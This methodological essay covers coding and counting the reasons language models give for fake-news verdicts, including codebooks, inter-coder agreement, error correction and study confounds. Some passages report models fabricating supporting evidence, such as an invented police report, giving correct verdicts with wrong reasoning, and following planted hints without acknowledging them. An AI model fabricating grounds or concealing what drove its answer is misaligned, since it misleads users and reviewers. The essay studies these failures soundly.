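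Suppose a model judges the article fake and gives the six reasons below. The explanation is invented, and each reason gets one label per codebook. (Wang and colleagues themselves kept only three categories per summary.)

| Stated reason | Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first Super Bowl did take place on 15 January 1967. | Timeline | No suitable option | Factuality |
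| 2. Marching bands played at halftime, and the Three Stooges did not appear. | Facts | C: conflicting facts | Factuality |
| 3. NALEE, the archive it cites, does not seem to exist. | Entities | B: lack of evidence or credible sources | Factuality |
| 4. It gives no link to the footage it describes. | Sources | E: insufficient supporting materials | Others |
| 5. A football league would hardly have booked a slapstick act for its championship game. | Facts, for want of anything closer | J: other | Common sense |
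| 6. The tone is exaggerated throughout. | Style | H: oversimplification or exaggeration | Textual description |

Source signals make up one in six signals under the first codebook, two in five under the second and none under the third. Fact signals make up two in six, one in five and three in six, respectively. If three papers each reported one of these results for a different model, readers might conclude that one model checks sources and another checks facts, even though all three codebooks were applied to the same explanation.

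Some of these labels are debatable. A coder could file NALEE under sources in the first column, which would double the source count there. The rules proposed above settle that case and add the missing information:

| Reason | Category | Counts for | Specific passage or claim? | Checkable from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date of the game | Timeline | Real | Yes | No |
| 2. No performance | Fact | Fake | Yes | No |
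| 3. NALEE | Source | Fake | Yes | No |
| 4. No link to the footage | Source | Fake | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Unlikely booking | Plausibility | Fake | Yes | No |
| 6. Exaggerated tone | Style | Fake | No | Yes, though it is a matter of judgment |

Without the column for direction, the correct date would look like a reason for calling the article fake. The last column also helps anyone reviewing the verdict. The two reasons a reader could check from the article alone are weak, since plenty of real stories lack links or have an excitable tone. Reason 2 would settle whether the article is fake, but checking it takes outside records, such as the old newspapers and photograph archives that Snopes searched.

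### Categories fixed in advance or drawn from the explanations

Researchers can write a list of categories before they see any explanations, or read a sample of explanations and group what they find. Wu and colleagues wrote their list first, starting from earlier literature that emphasised sources and correctness. Leite and colleagues also began with a list, using signals defined by experts. Huang and colleagues grouped the explanations they read, and Hu and colleagues appear to have done the same by hand.

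A fixed list of categories lets researchers compare models and studies, and it keeps them from redrawing the boundaries after seeing which version gives the most striking result. But the list reflects what its designers expected. Experts designed the W3C signals to help people and software identify trustworthy web content, not to describe a language model's reasons.

Categories drawn from explanations can include reasons that nobody expected, but they also reflect peculiarities of the sample. "Doctored images or videos" is one of Huang and colleagues' nine reasons, and one explanation with that label begins "It is a doctored image", even though ChatGPT received only text. The category probably exists because the datasets contain many social media posts about pictures. The list also has no reasons for believing a story, because every item in the sample was fake. ChatGPT helped to decide which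 reasons overlapped, so it helped define the categories for its own explanations.

Combining the two methods avoids most of this. The researcher can start with style, source, timeline and fact, and add plausibility, unverified and "other". Two people then code a pilot sample of perhaps 100 explanations, half of them for "real" verdicts, and read everything that ended up in "other". If the same kind of reason keeps appearing there, it gets its own category. Hu and colleagues put only 4% of their Chinese samples and 8% of their English ones in "others", so a short list can cover most rationales, although broad headings like "factuality" make that easier.

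After the pilot, the researcher freezes the codebook and applies it to new explanations, because the categories will fit the sample they were drawn from. If a later model gives a new kind of reason, the researcher can make it a subcategory of "other", which keeps old and new totals comparable.

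## Coding the explanations and measuring the coder's errors

Once the codebook is frozen, a person or a model has to apply it to hundreds or thousands of explanations. Either will make mistakes. For example, if a coder marks style too readily, the tally will include more style signals than the explanations contain.

### People first, without the answers

The two people who coded the pilot code a fresh sample separately and measure their agreement on it, because the codebook already fits the pilot. A good detector makes few errors, so a random sample may contain few wrong verdicts. It therefore helps to draw the sample from four groups: fake articles judged fake or real, and real articles judged fake or real. The coders then settle their disagreements, with a third person if necessary, to produce a set of reference labels.

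If a model will code the rest of the explanations, researchers can use some of the reference labels to improve its prompt and keep the others for a final test. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn that a model's score will be too high if its prompt includes test examples. They also advise deciding in advance how much agreement the study needs, so that nobody keeps adjusting the prompt until the score looks good.

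The human coders should not know whether each verdict was correct. Suppose an explanation includes the sentence "the details of the broadcast do not fit together". A coder who knows that the article is fake, and that its false detail is a date, may read this as a timeline signal. If the same sentence appeared in a false positive, the coder might dismiss it as vague. Wang and colleagues compare the signals behind correct and incorrect verdicts, and coders who knew the outcomes could create a difference between the two even if the explanations did not differ.

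Explanations usually give away the verdict, so what researchers can hide is the article's true label. That does not work for coders who know that every article in the test set is fake, as in theirs. Adding some real articles solves the problem. (The prompt for their model coder did not mention that all the articles were fake.)

In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond to misinformation, the researchers blinded the graders by removing the label for the experimental condition and shuffling the rows. No grader saw another's sheet. In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) hid the names of publishers and authors from their experts, but let the experts consult each other when in doubt. Consultation may improve the reference labels, but it also makes the experts' agreement a poor measure of how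 clear the criteria are.

### Three ranked categories or yes/no answers

Wang and colleagues used a model to code each reasoning summary. The model had to fill three places with categories "ranked from strongest to weakest influence", entering "none" in any place it didn't need. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figures for this coding. The 93.5% agreement in their paper is between two researchers who checked whether the generated articles were suitable as fakes.

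The coder sees only the summary, so it can rank reasons by their emphasis there but not by their influence on the verdict. It judges emphasis by which reasons come first, are repeated or are described as decisive. If an article's tone determined the verdict but the summary is mostly about dates, the coder will probably put timeline first. The order may be unreliable even as a ranking of emphasis. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that models asked for several labels appear to predict them one at a time instead of considering them jointly.

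Because the number of places is fixed, a higher count for one category can lower the count for another. Suppose that one detector's 100 summaries all discuss facts, entities and style, in that order of emphasis, so each category gets a count of 100. A second detector's summaries give the same reasons but also discuss dates at length. Timeline then takes one of the three places, and the count for style drops from 100 to 0, although both sets of summaries mention style equally often.

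The label "none" also causes problems, because its total combines summaries with only one or two kinds of reason and summaries with no reason. A coder that tends to avoid "none" may instead rank a passing remark third.

It is better to ask a separate yes/no question about each category, such as "Does the explanation give any style reason for the verdict?" The total for style then depends only on the answers about style. The percentages can add up to more than 100. They should not be converted into shares of all signals, because each category's figure would then depend on the others again. Yes/no answers don't record how many reasons of one kind an explanation gives, but neither does the three-category rule, which forbids repetition.

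Separate questions take more computation and may not make the coder much more accurate. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared them with a single structured answer covering all the labels. With an 8-billion-parameter model, separate questions raised the F1 score, which falls with both missed labels and false alarms, from 0.821 to 0.848 for "neutral" but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.903 for "negative". The main reason to use separate questions is therefore the arithmetic of the totals.

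The wording of the question put to the coder also matters, because a text can mention something without treating it as a reason. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied 10,276 reasoning traces from models that had changed their answers to match a hint planted in the prompt. Three automatic coders decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint. A list of text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces, and the same list backed by a panel of three models found one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. The coders also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve under the panel and seventh under Sonnet.

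For news explanations, the coder should judge whether the text gives something as a reason for the verdict. A reason that appears in a trace but is then rejected would get a "no". The coder can judge this from the text, but no coder can determine whether a reason influenced the verdict.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose two people have answered the yes/no question about source signals for 200 explanations:

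| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A: no | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of 200 explanations, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by chance. Coder A says yes 35% of the time and Coder B 40%, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.35 × 0.40 = 14% of cases and both would say no in 0.65 × 0.60 = 39%. The chance agreement is therefore 0.53. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

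kappa = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Verbal labels are less helpful because they depend on the scale. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026) uses a common scale that labels 0.68 "substantial", while the scale Pratelli and colleagues use would label it "moderate". Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Here Coder B finds source signals in 40% of explanations and Coder A in 35%, a gap that could matter if the study compares two detectors. Printing the whole table avoids both problems.

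Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edits had changed the intended feature. One said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the edits, but the agreement expected by chance was also 98%, so kappa was 0.00.

In other cases, kappa is low because of a real failure, even though the percentage agreement is high. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels for the rhetorical strategies in 300 sentences with the majority vote of 9 to 11 people. For the label "none of these", agreement was 95% and kappa 0.12. The people applied the label to one sentence and GPT-4o to fifteen. Positive agreement makes the failure easier to see. It is twice the number of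 cases where both coders said yes, divided by the total number of yeses from both coders. That gives 2 × 60 / 150 = 0.80 for the source example above, but only 2 × 1 / 16 = 0.125 for "none of these".

Rare categories, which may well include timeline, need a larger sample or a deliberate search for examples. In the cyber-fraud study, the human coders agreed least on two categories, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.49. Each had fewer than 30 positive cases, too few for a stable kappa. For a category found in 5.7% of its records, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) tested coders on 50 records that a model had flagged and 50 that it had not. The researchers note that a kappa from such a sample does not describe the full collection. For example, a coder that correctly labels 90% of the explanations with a category and 90% of those without it would have a kappa of 0.80 against perfect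 labels if half the explanations contained the category, but only 0.43 if 5% did.

### What goes wrong with model coders

A model can label most items correctly and still get the overall proportions wrong. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four models label YouTube replies as rational or not, using five versions of the prompt. Most of the 20 combinations had an accuracy of 84% or 85%. Yet in all but four of the 20, the share of replies labelled rational differed significantly from the share in the human labels. Most also showed a link between rationality and the kind of video, which the human labels did not show. Simulated coders with random errors did not reproduce this pattern. The models' labels matched one another more closely than they matched the human labels, so averaging several models would not have removed the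 error.

One likely cause is that models rely too little on the codebook's definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions in three political codebooks, so that the label "rally", for example, might come with the definition of a march. A coder that followed the definitions would have changed its labels to match. On news reports of US protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, did so 10.75% of the time and kept the original label 55.80% of the time. Training it on human-labelled examples mostly strengthened this tendency. Larger models may follow definitions more closely, but a study should test this. A good test set would include many explanations where the codebook departs from everyday usage. For example, an explanation that points to an impossible date has to be coded as timeline, not fact.

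Irrelevant details can also affect a model's labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. Quotations in an explanation could have a similar effect. A coder might mark style as a reason because the explanation quotes the word "SHOCKING", even if the complaint is about the statistic that follows it.

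Using a coder from the same model family as the detector adds another risk. Wang and colleagues used one Gemini model to code summaries written by another. If both models treat any mention of an unfamiliar institute as a factual error, the coder may label the reason "fact" where a person would label it "source". When a sentence is vague, the coder may also fill in the reason it would have given.

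Nobody seems to have measured whether models share errors on fake-news explanations, but they share errors in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

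Using a coder from another company is therefore sensible, but it only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors even across companies, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors among graders from different vendors. Agreement between two models cannot rule out such errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a consistent error that models share leaves no contradiction to detect. Finding these shared errors requires human labels.

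In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how often coding errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk was unrelated to how well human coders agreed, so a high kappa between two people does not show that a model can replace them.

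In the same study, using only 100 human labels kept the rate of false discoveries at around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave a rate of 30–40%. A small human sample will miss many real differences, but a researcher with only a few hundred explanations should probably code them all by hand.

### Correcting a count for the coder's errors

When there are too many explanations for that, researchers can use the reference labels to correct the model's totals. To do this, they need the coder's *sensitivity*, the share of explanations with a style reason that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of explanations without one that it leaves unflagged.

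Suppose a coder with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags style in 40% of explanations. The flags include 90% of the explanations that do give a style reason and, by mistake, 20% of those that do not. If the true rate is *t*, then:

0.40 = 0.90 × *t* + 0.20 × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

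*t* = (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 29%

Of 1,000 explanations, about 286 would give a style reason. The coder would correctly flag 257 of these and wrongly flag 143 of the other 714. More than a third of its 400 flags would therefore be wrong, even though its error rates, a 10% miss rate and a 20% false-positive rate, look tolerable.

Coders can also undercount. In the study of conspiracy beliefs, people found appeals to credible sources in 52 of the 300 sentences. GPT-4o flagged 30 of those and 6 others, or 12% of the sentences, compared with 17% in the human labels.

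The corrected figure is uncertain because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the style example came from 1,000 explanations coded by the model, and the error rates came from 100 human-coded explanations with a style reason and 100 without, the 95% interval would run from about 18% to 37%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so extra human coding should go mainly to explanations without style reasons. Using the model's flags to choose which explanations humans code would distort both error rates unless researchers reweight the results.

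With a specificity of 0.80, the coder would flag 20% of explanations even if none of them gave a style reason, and the correction formula gives a negative rate if the coder flags less than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a model with a measured sensitivity of 61/70 and specificity of 91/94, sets negative results to zero. The correction also can't help when the coder flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations where this happened and concludes that a near-zero flag rate is weak evidence about the true rate.

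A more serious problem arises when researchers apply the same correction to two groups for which the coder's error rates differ. Suppose 30% of explanations give a style reason, whether the verdict is correct or wrong. The coder's sensitivity is 0.90 for both groups, but its specificity is 0.90 for correct verdicts and 0.80 for wrong ones, perhaps because the wording differs. It will flag 34% of the first group and 41% of the second. If the researchers correct both figures with the average specificity of 0.85, they get 25% and 35%. The true rates are equal, but the correction has widened the false gap from 7 to 9 percentage points.

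*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same error correction to two groups can reverse the comparison between them. This happened in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, where the grading models were much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Researchers comparing correct with wrong verdicts, or one detector with another, should therefore measure the coder's error rates separately for each group.

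### Checking that the cue is in the article

Even a coder who made no errors would count reasons that refer to nothing in the article. An explanation that gives a sensational headline as a reason is coded as style, even if the headline reads "Council approves budget". Someone should therefore open the article in a separate step and check that the cue is there. For the tap-water article, the checker would confirm that the text gives the date 29 February 2023 and cites the institute. If the reason is that something is missing, such as a link, the checker would confirm that it is absent. This check should come after the category coding, because reading the article can reveal whether the verdict was right.

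People should do this check for style, because models tend to find sensationalism where experts do not. Pratelli and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three experts to classify 352 Italian news articles, with four possible answers from "sensational" to "neutral". Two of the three experts read each article. The kappa between the model and the experts was only 0.17. Among the articles on which the experts agreed, they called 188 neutral, while GPT-4o called only 84 neutral. A model with this tendency would confirm many complaints about tone that an expert would reject.

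Agreement rose to 0.55 when the researchers reduced the four answers to two, sensational or neutral. Part of that gain is automatic, because most of the disagreements had been between neighbouring answers. *Beyond Belief* reported a similar result with human graders, whose kappa was 0.54 on a three-point scale and 0.93 when only yes or no counted. GPT-4o did better on some criteria from the start, such as whether an article negatively targets a person or group, where its kappa with the experts was 0.71. But all of the kappas between model and experts exclude articles on which the two experts disagreed (72 of 340 for sensational language), so they probably overstate how well the model would do on a full set.

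Source and fact signals need the check for a different reason, which is that models invent supporting details. *CANDY* collected 22,000 explanations from eleven models for their verdicts on Chinese news claims. Annotators compared them with published fact-checks and found 4,891 flawed. Two annotators labelled each explanation and a third settled disagreements, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa that allows for more than two coders) of 0.76. They sorted the flaws into seven types:

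| Type of flaw | What the explanation does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Invents grounds with no basis in real information | 1,703 |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts known facts | 1,340 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | Speculates from broad or superficial criteria | 716 |
| Under-informativeness | Is too cautious to say anything useful | 451 |
| Context inconsistency | Contradicts the text that the user supplied | 362 |
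| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts itself | 314 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Departs from the task | 5 |

In one invented story, a butcher in Jilin Province killed 12 people over a land dispute. The model called the claim true, citing a police report and confirmation from the local government. A category coder would correctly record a source signal in favour of "real". The claim mentioned neither source, so checking the explanation against the claim would catch both.

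The check is worth doing for correct verdicts too. In *CANDY*, 428 of the flawed explanations accompanied a correct verdict, and 132 of those contained fabricated grounds. To show how much invented cues affect the results, researchers can report two totals for each category, one for all stated reasons and one for only those whose cue is in the article.

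## Reading the counts: what published tallies show

When Gemini 3 Flash correctly called an article fake, its reasoning summaries mostly cited factual errors and wrong people or organisations. When it wrongly called a fake article real, the summaries more often cited context and factual claims. Wang and colleagues, who made this comparison, conclude that models could benefit from better reasoning about contextual details and subtle distortions. That may be good advice, but the comparison gives it little support because every article in their test set is fake.

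### Six ways to write a fake article

The set contains 6,798 articles. Wang and colleagues collected claims that Snopes had checked, then had language models, mainly GPT-5 mini, write six kinds of fake news:

- *Direct prompting*: a story invented from a topic alone
- *False statement expansion*: a story built around a false claim
- *Minor misrepresentation*: small changes to factual details
- *Fact mismatch*: a true claim in a context that does not belong to it
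- *Contextual fabrication*: invented background around a claim
- *Style imitation*: a false story in the manner of an existing news article

A smaller model then revised half of the articles in one to three rounds. For the other half, it wrote three versions of each article and kept the one it rated most convincing. The table shows the share of articles that three detectors classified as fake. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning settings.

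| Kind of falsity | Gemini 3 Flash, successive rounds | Gemini 3 Flash, best of three | GPT-5.1, successive rounds | GPT-4o, successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 91.5% | 90.1% | 67.4% | 10.4% |
| False statement expansion | 94.7% | 95.4% | 87.6% | 29.2% |
| Minor misrepresentation | 66.0% | 60.7% | 51.7% | 1.6% |
| Fact mismatch | 65.8% | 63.2% | 47.3% | 1.8% |
| Contextual fabrication | 78.1% | 70.2% | 56.5% | 1.6% |
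| Style imitation | 74.9% | 76.6% | 63.7% | 12.4% |

Gemini caught more than nine in ten of the stories that were false at their core, but only about two in three when the falsehood was a small change or a misplaced context. Wang and colleagues suggest that detectors did well in earlier studies partly because most of the test stories were wholly invented. Mixed-truth articles, which combine false details with accurate ones, are harder to detect.

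They also randomly assigned each article one of four kinds of revision: invented authorities, invented background details, a more journalistic style, or extra true statements. Gemini detected articles with invented authorities or background details more often than those with a more journalistic style or extra true statements, and GPT-5.1 showed much the same pattern. Wang and colleagues think the invented authorities gave the model more false claims to check.

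This result is better evidence of what affects the verdict than the tally of reasons is, because the treatments were assigned to articles at random. It fits the tally, where entities are prominent among the reasons for correct verdicts. But the treatments were compared only with one another, so the result doesn't show whether invented authorities raised detection or polishing lowered it.

A radar chart shows the tally of reasons, and the text gives no percentages. "Facts" is a prominent reason for both correct and incorrect verdicts. This is possible because a model can justify a "real" verdict by listing the accurate statements in a partly false article and still miss the false one.

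### Wrong verdicts, or just "real" ones?

These articles are all fake, so every correct verdict is "fake" and every error is "real". Comparing the reasons for correct and incorrect verdicts therefore also compares the reasons for answering "fake" and "real", which would differ even if the model never made a mistake. For example, in *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), models asked for keywords to justify their ratings of news outlets often cited "sensationalism" for unreliable outlets and neutrality for reliable ones.

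Suppose that, on the fake articles, Gemini mentions context in 20% of its explanations for "fake" and 50% of its explanations for "real". (These figures are invented.) Adding real articles could give either of these results:

| Verdict | Context cited, fake articles | Real articles, if context goes with saying "real" | Real articles, if context goes with missing a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
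| "Real" | 50% | 50% | 20% |

If a model cites context in 50% of its "real" verdicts on fake articles, we need the figure for real articles to interpret that number. If that figure is also 50%, citing context is just how the model justifies "real" verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. If it is 20%, the model cites context more often when it mistakes a fake article for a real one, and convincing background may contribute to the mistake.

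A second problem is that the correct verdicts and the errors come from different mixtures of articles. Wang and colleagues could address this without new data. Each kind of falsity makes up a sixth of the set, so the detection rates imply that Gemini made 5,253 correct verdicts and 1,545 errors at the medium setting. Minor misrepresentation, fact mismatch and contextual fabrication account for 72% of the errors but 44% of the correct verdicts. Direct prompting and false statement expansion account for 10% of the errors and 40% of the correct verdicts.

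Some of these articles were built around a misleading context, so their summaries may mention context more often, whatever the verdict. Topic could have a similar effect, since both Gemini and GPT-5.1 did better on AI and technology than on COVID-19 and public health. Comparing reasons within one kind of falsity would remove much of this difference. Among the minor misrepresentations, for instance, Gemini caught 718 articles and missed 415, which is plenty to compare. The two groups would still differ in verdict, since Gemini called the caught articles "fake" and the missed ones "real".

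Without real articles, the detection rates are also hard to interpret, since a program that always answered "fake" would score 100%. A classifier can catch most false items and still misjudge many true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that its classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, recognised 92.3% of false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but only 52.2% of true or mostly true ones, at the cut-off the researchers chose.

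Reasoning may make a model more likely to call a claim fake. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, compared two reasoning models with two models that answer without a long reasoning trace. The reasoning models caught more of the fake claims but also tended to call claims fake in general. The researchers attribute this to what they call over-verification, in which the models check more details and one apparent fault is often enough for them to call a claim fake. Some of Gemini's improvement at the higher reasoning setting could have the same cause.

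Lai's test offers some evidence that Gemini 3 Flash doesn't answer "fake" indiscriminately. The model labeled only 1.0% of real entertainment articles and 0.8% of real hard-news articles fake, compared with 20.9% and 12.1% for GPT-5.2. But those articles came from an older collection, and Lai did not ask the models for step-by-step reasoning, so the rates may not hold for new, machine-written articles. Lai's coded errors can't fill the gap in the tally of reasons either, because they are all "fake" verdicts on real articles.

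### Which real articles to add

The best additions would be accurate articles that otherwise resemble the fake ones. Wang and colleagues already have 2,000 claims that Snopes found to be true. The same models could write accurate articles of the same length about these claims, and the smaller model could revise those articles by polishing the style or adding true statements, but not by adding invented authorities, which would make them fake. People would have to check the results, since a model asked for an accurate article can still include invented details. A fair comparison would then use fake articles revised in the same two ways.

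Using only journalists' articles as the real news would create a new confound, because all the real articles would be human-written and all the fake ones machine-written. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that detectors did much worse on real news paraphrased by a language model than on real news written by people. Those detectors are old, but a current model might also treat signs of machine writing as evidence that an article is fake. Including both human-written and machine-paraphrased real articles would show whether it does.

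Matched items also show which complaints a model makes whether or not an answer is faulty. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated technical document, and paired each faulty answer with a correct one that cites the replacement. Claude raised some complaint about 19 of the 48 correct answers, but never that the document was out of date. Without the correct answers, readers could easily have assumed that such complaints were responses to real faults.

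Once the same blinded coder has labelled all the explanations, the results belong in four groups:

| | Fake article | Real article |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake" verdict | Caught fake | False positive |
| "Real" verdict | Missed fake | Cleared real article |

To find out what is distinctive about missed fakes, a researcher should compare them with real articles that the model cleared, because the verdict is "real" in both groups. For the same reason, the researcher should compare false positives with caught fakes, where both verdicts are "fake". Either comparison would identify reasons that accompany errors, but showing that those reasons cause the errors would require editing the articles.

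The two comparisons need very different amounts of data. If Gemini labeled 1% of real articles fake, 1,000 real articles would yield about 990 cleared articles but only 10 false positives, and collecting 100 false positives would take about 10,000. Researchers on a small budget can therefore learn something about missed fakes, the errors Wang and colleagues wanted to explain, but probably not much about false positives.

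### What GPT-3.5 gave as reasons

Two older tallies cover GPT-3.5, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Hu and colleagues coded 500 explanations in each language, from datasets that mix real and fake items. An explanation could fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Chinese: share | Chinese: macro F1 | English: share | English: macro F1 |
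|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual description | 65% | 0.706 | 71% | 0.653 |
| Common sense | 71% | 0.698 | 60% | 0.680 |
| Factuality | 17% | 0.629 | 24% | 0.626 |
| Others | 4% | 0.649 | 8% | 0.704 |
| Full test set | – | 0.677 | – | 0.666 |

GPT-3.5's reasons concerned wording and plausibility far more often than facts. The verdicts it justified with facts were worse than average in both languages. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model was making up facts, as it did about the marriage age in China.

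The drop in performance is less certain than it looks. Only about 85 Chinese and 120 English explanations mentioned facts, so either score could be off by about 0.1 by chance. The model may also have cited facts more often on harder items, in which case its verdicts might have been poor whatever reasons it gave. Hu and colleagues had both real and fake items but did not split the shares by verdict, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 cited textual description mainly to call articles fake or to call them real.

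Huang and colleagues obtained a different ranking from the same model. When ChatGPT chose from their list of reasons for items already identified as fake, a lack of evidence or credible sources was the most common reason on almost all of the nine datasets. Informal or vague language ranked third on most of them and nearly tied for first on FakeNewsNet, a collection of news from social media. On a set of COVID-19 stories, the most common reason was emotional bias or misleading intent. Conflicting facts were relatively common there and among short political statements, which Huang and colleagues attribute to obvious factual errors in those sets, such as the claim that 5G spreads COVID-19.

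When ChatGPT picked more than one reason, the most frequent pair was lack of evidence and informal language. Both are unsurprising in a social media post, whether or not it is true, and most short posts and one-sentence political statements cite no evidence. Since Huang and colleagues did not ask for reasons about real items, their counts cannot show that a lack of evidence distinguishes fake items from real ones, or even that ChatGPT would cite it less often for real ones.

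They also asked people to judge 40 fake stories that ChatGPT had written, mixed with real news. The readers recognised the fakes in 54.8% of 223 judgments. Those who answered "fake" gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of evidence or credible source | 36.2% |
| Unauthoritative or informal expressions | 23.9% |
| Fact conflict | 18.4% |
| Oversimplification or emotional bias | 13.5% |
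| Lack of context | 6.1% |
| Other | 1.9% |

People and ChatGPT both cite missing evidence most often, but this is weak evidence that they judge news alike, because they assessed different stories and ChatGPT already had the answer. The questionnaire, as Huang and colleagues print it, also has no option for informal expressions. That reason accounts for nearly a quarter of the responses, so it is unclear which answers that figure represents. Readers who thought a story was real did not have to give a reason, so the human figures, like ChatGPT's, cover only reasons for calling a story fake.

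### Have models moved from style to facts?

Put side by side, the tallies by Hu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues suggest progress. GPT-3.5 judged news by its wording and by what seemed likely, and a few years later Gemini 3 Flash was checking facts and names. But almost everything else about the two studies differs as well:

| What changed | Hu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | How to isolate its effect |
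|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Give both models the same new articles and prompt |
| Articles | Chinese social media posts and English celebrity news, real and fake | Synthetic news articles, all fake | Run one model on both sets |
| Prompt and text coded | Step-by-step explanation | 0-or-1 answer, with a summary of the reasoning | Use both methods with one model on the same articles |
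| Codebook and coder | Four categories, any number per explanation, coded by hand | Eight labels, top three only, coded by a model | Code the same explanations both ways |

The codebook alone might account for much of the change. Wang and colleagues have no category for implausibility, so their coder would probably have put many of GPT-3.5's common-sense reasons under facts. In the Chinese sample, common sense and factuality together would cover between 71% and 88% of explanations, depending on how many contain both, while textual description covers 65%. Facts would therefore already have been more common than style with GPT-3.5. In the English sample, either could be more common, since the combined category would cover 60% to 84% and textual description covers 71%.

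The counts also depend on the articles. A celebrity story or an alarmed post about maggots in cherries has plenty of stylistic features that a model can cite as signs of fake news. The synthetic articles are in a neutral, professional tone, and a quarter of them were revised further to sound more like standard news. This may be why Gemini rarely cited their style as a reason.

Some of the change is probably real, though. GPT-4o caught 1.6% of the minor misrepresentations that went through successive rounds, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 66.0% of the same articles. A greater tendency to label articles fake could explain part of that gap, but that tendency alone would also have led Gemini to mislabel many of the real articles in Lai's test, and it mislabeled hardly any. It is reasonable to think that newer models detect small factual errors that older ones missed. Neither tally shows whether they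 also rely less on style.

The easiest test would be to recode old explanations. Hu and colleagues have published the rationales they collected from GPT-3.5, so anyone could apply the newer set of eight labels to them and see how much of the difference disappears. Testing the effect of the model takes more care. Weibo21, one of the datasets Hu and colleagues used, contains posts from 2014 to 2021, and a current model's training data may include text about those stories. The model could then cite facts because its training data included a debunking of the story. Using articles published after the training data was collected would avoid this problem, and an older open model such as Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-3.5 if necessary.

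### Right verdict, wrong reason

Models sometimes reach a correct verdict for wrong reasons, but all these tallies treat the reasons behind a correct verdict as reasons that worked. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, measured how often this happens by scoring the verdict and the reasoning separately. They had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM, write 92 news stories containing errors about events, times, places or participants. Three models then judged the stories, and people checked the judgments by searching the web.

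| Model judging the stories | Correct verdicts | With correct reasoning | With wrong reasoning | With no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 57 | 8 | 1 |
| GLM-4 | 71 | 68 | 3 | 0 |

Overall, about one in ten correct verdicts that came with reasoning had wrong reasoning. GPT-4o and GLM-4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o gave wrong reasons more than three times as often. The numbers are small and the models are old, so the ranking matters less than the fact that accuracy did not reveal the difference.

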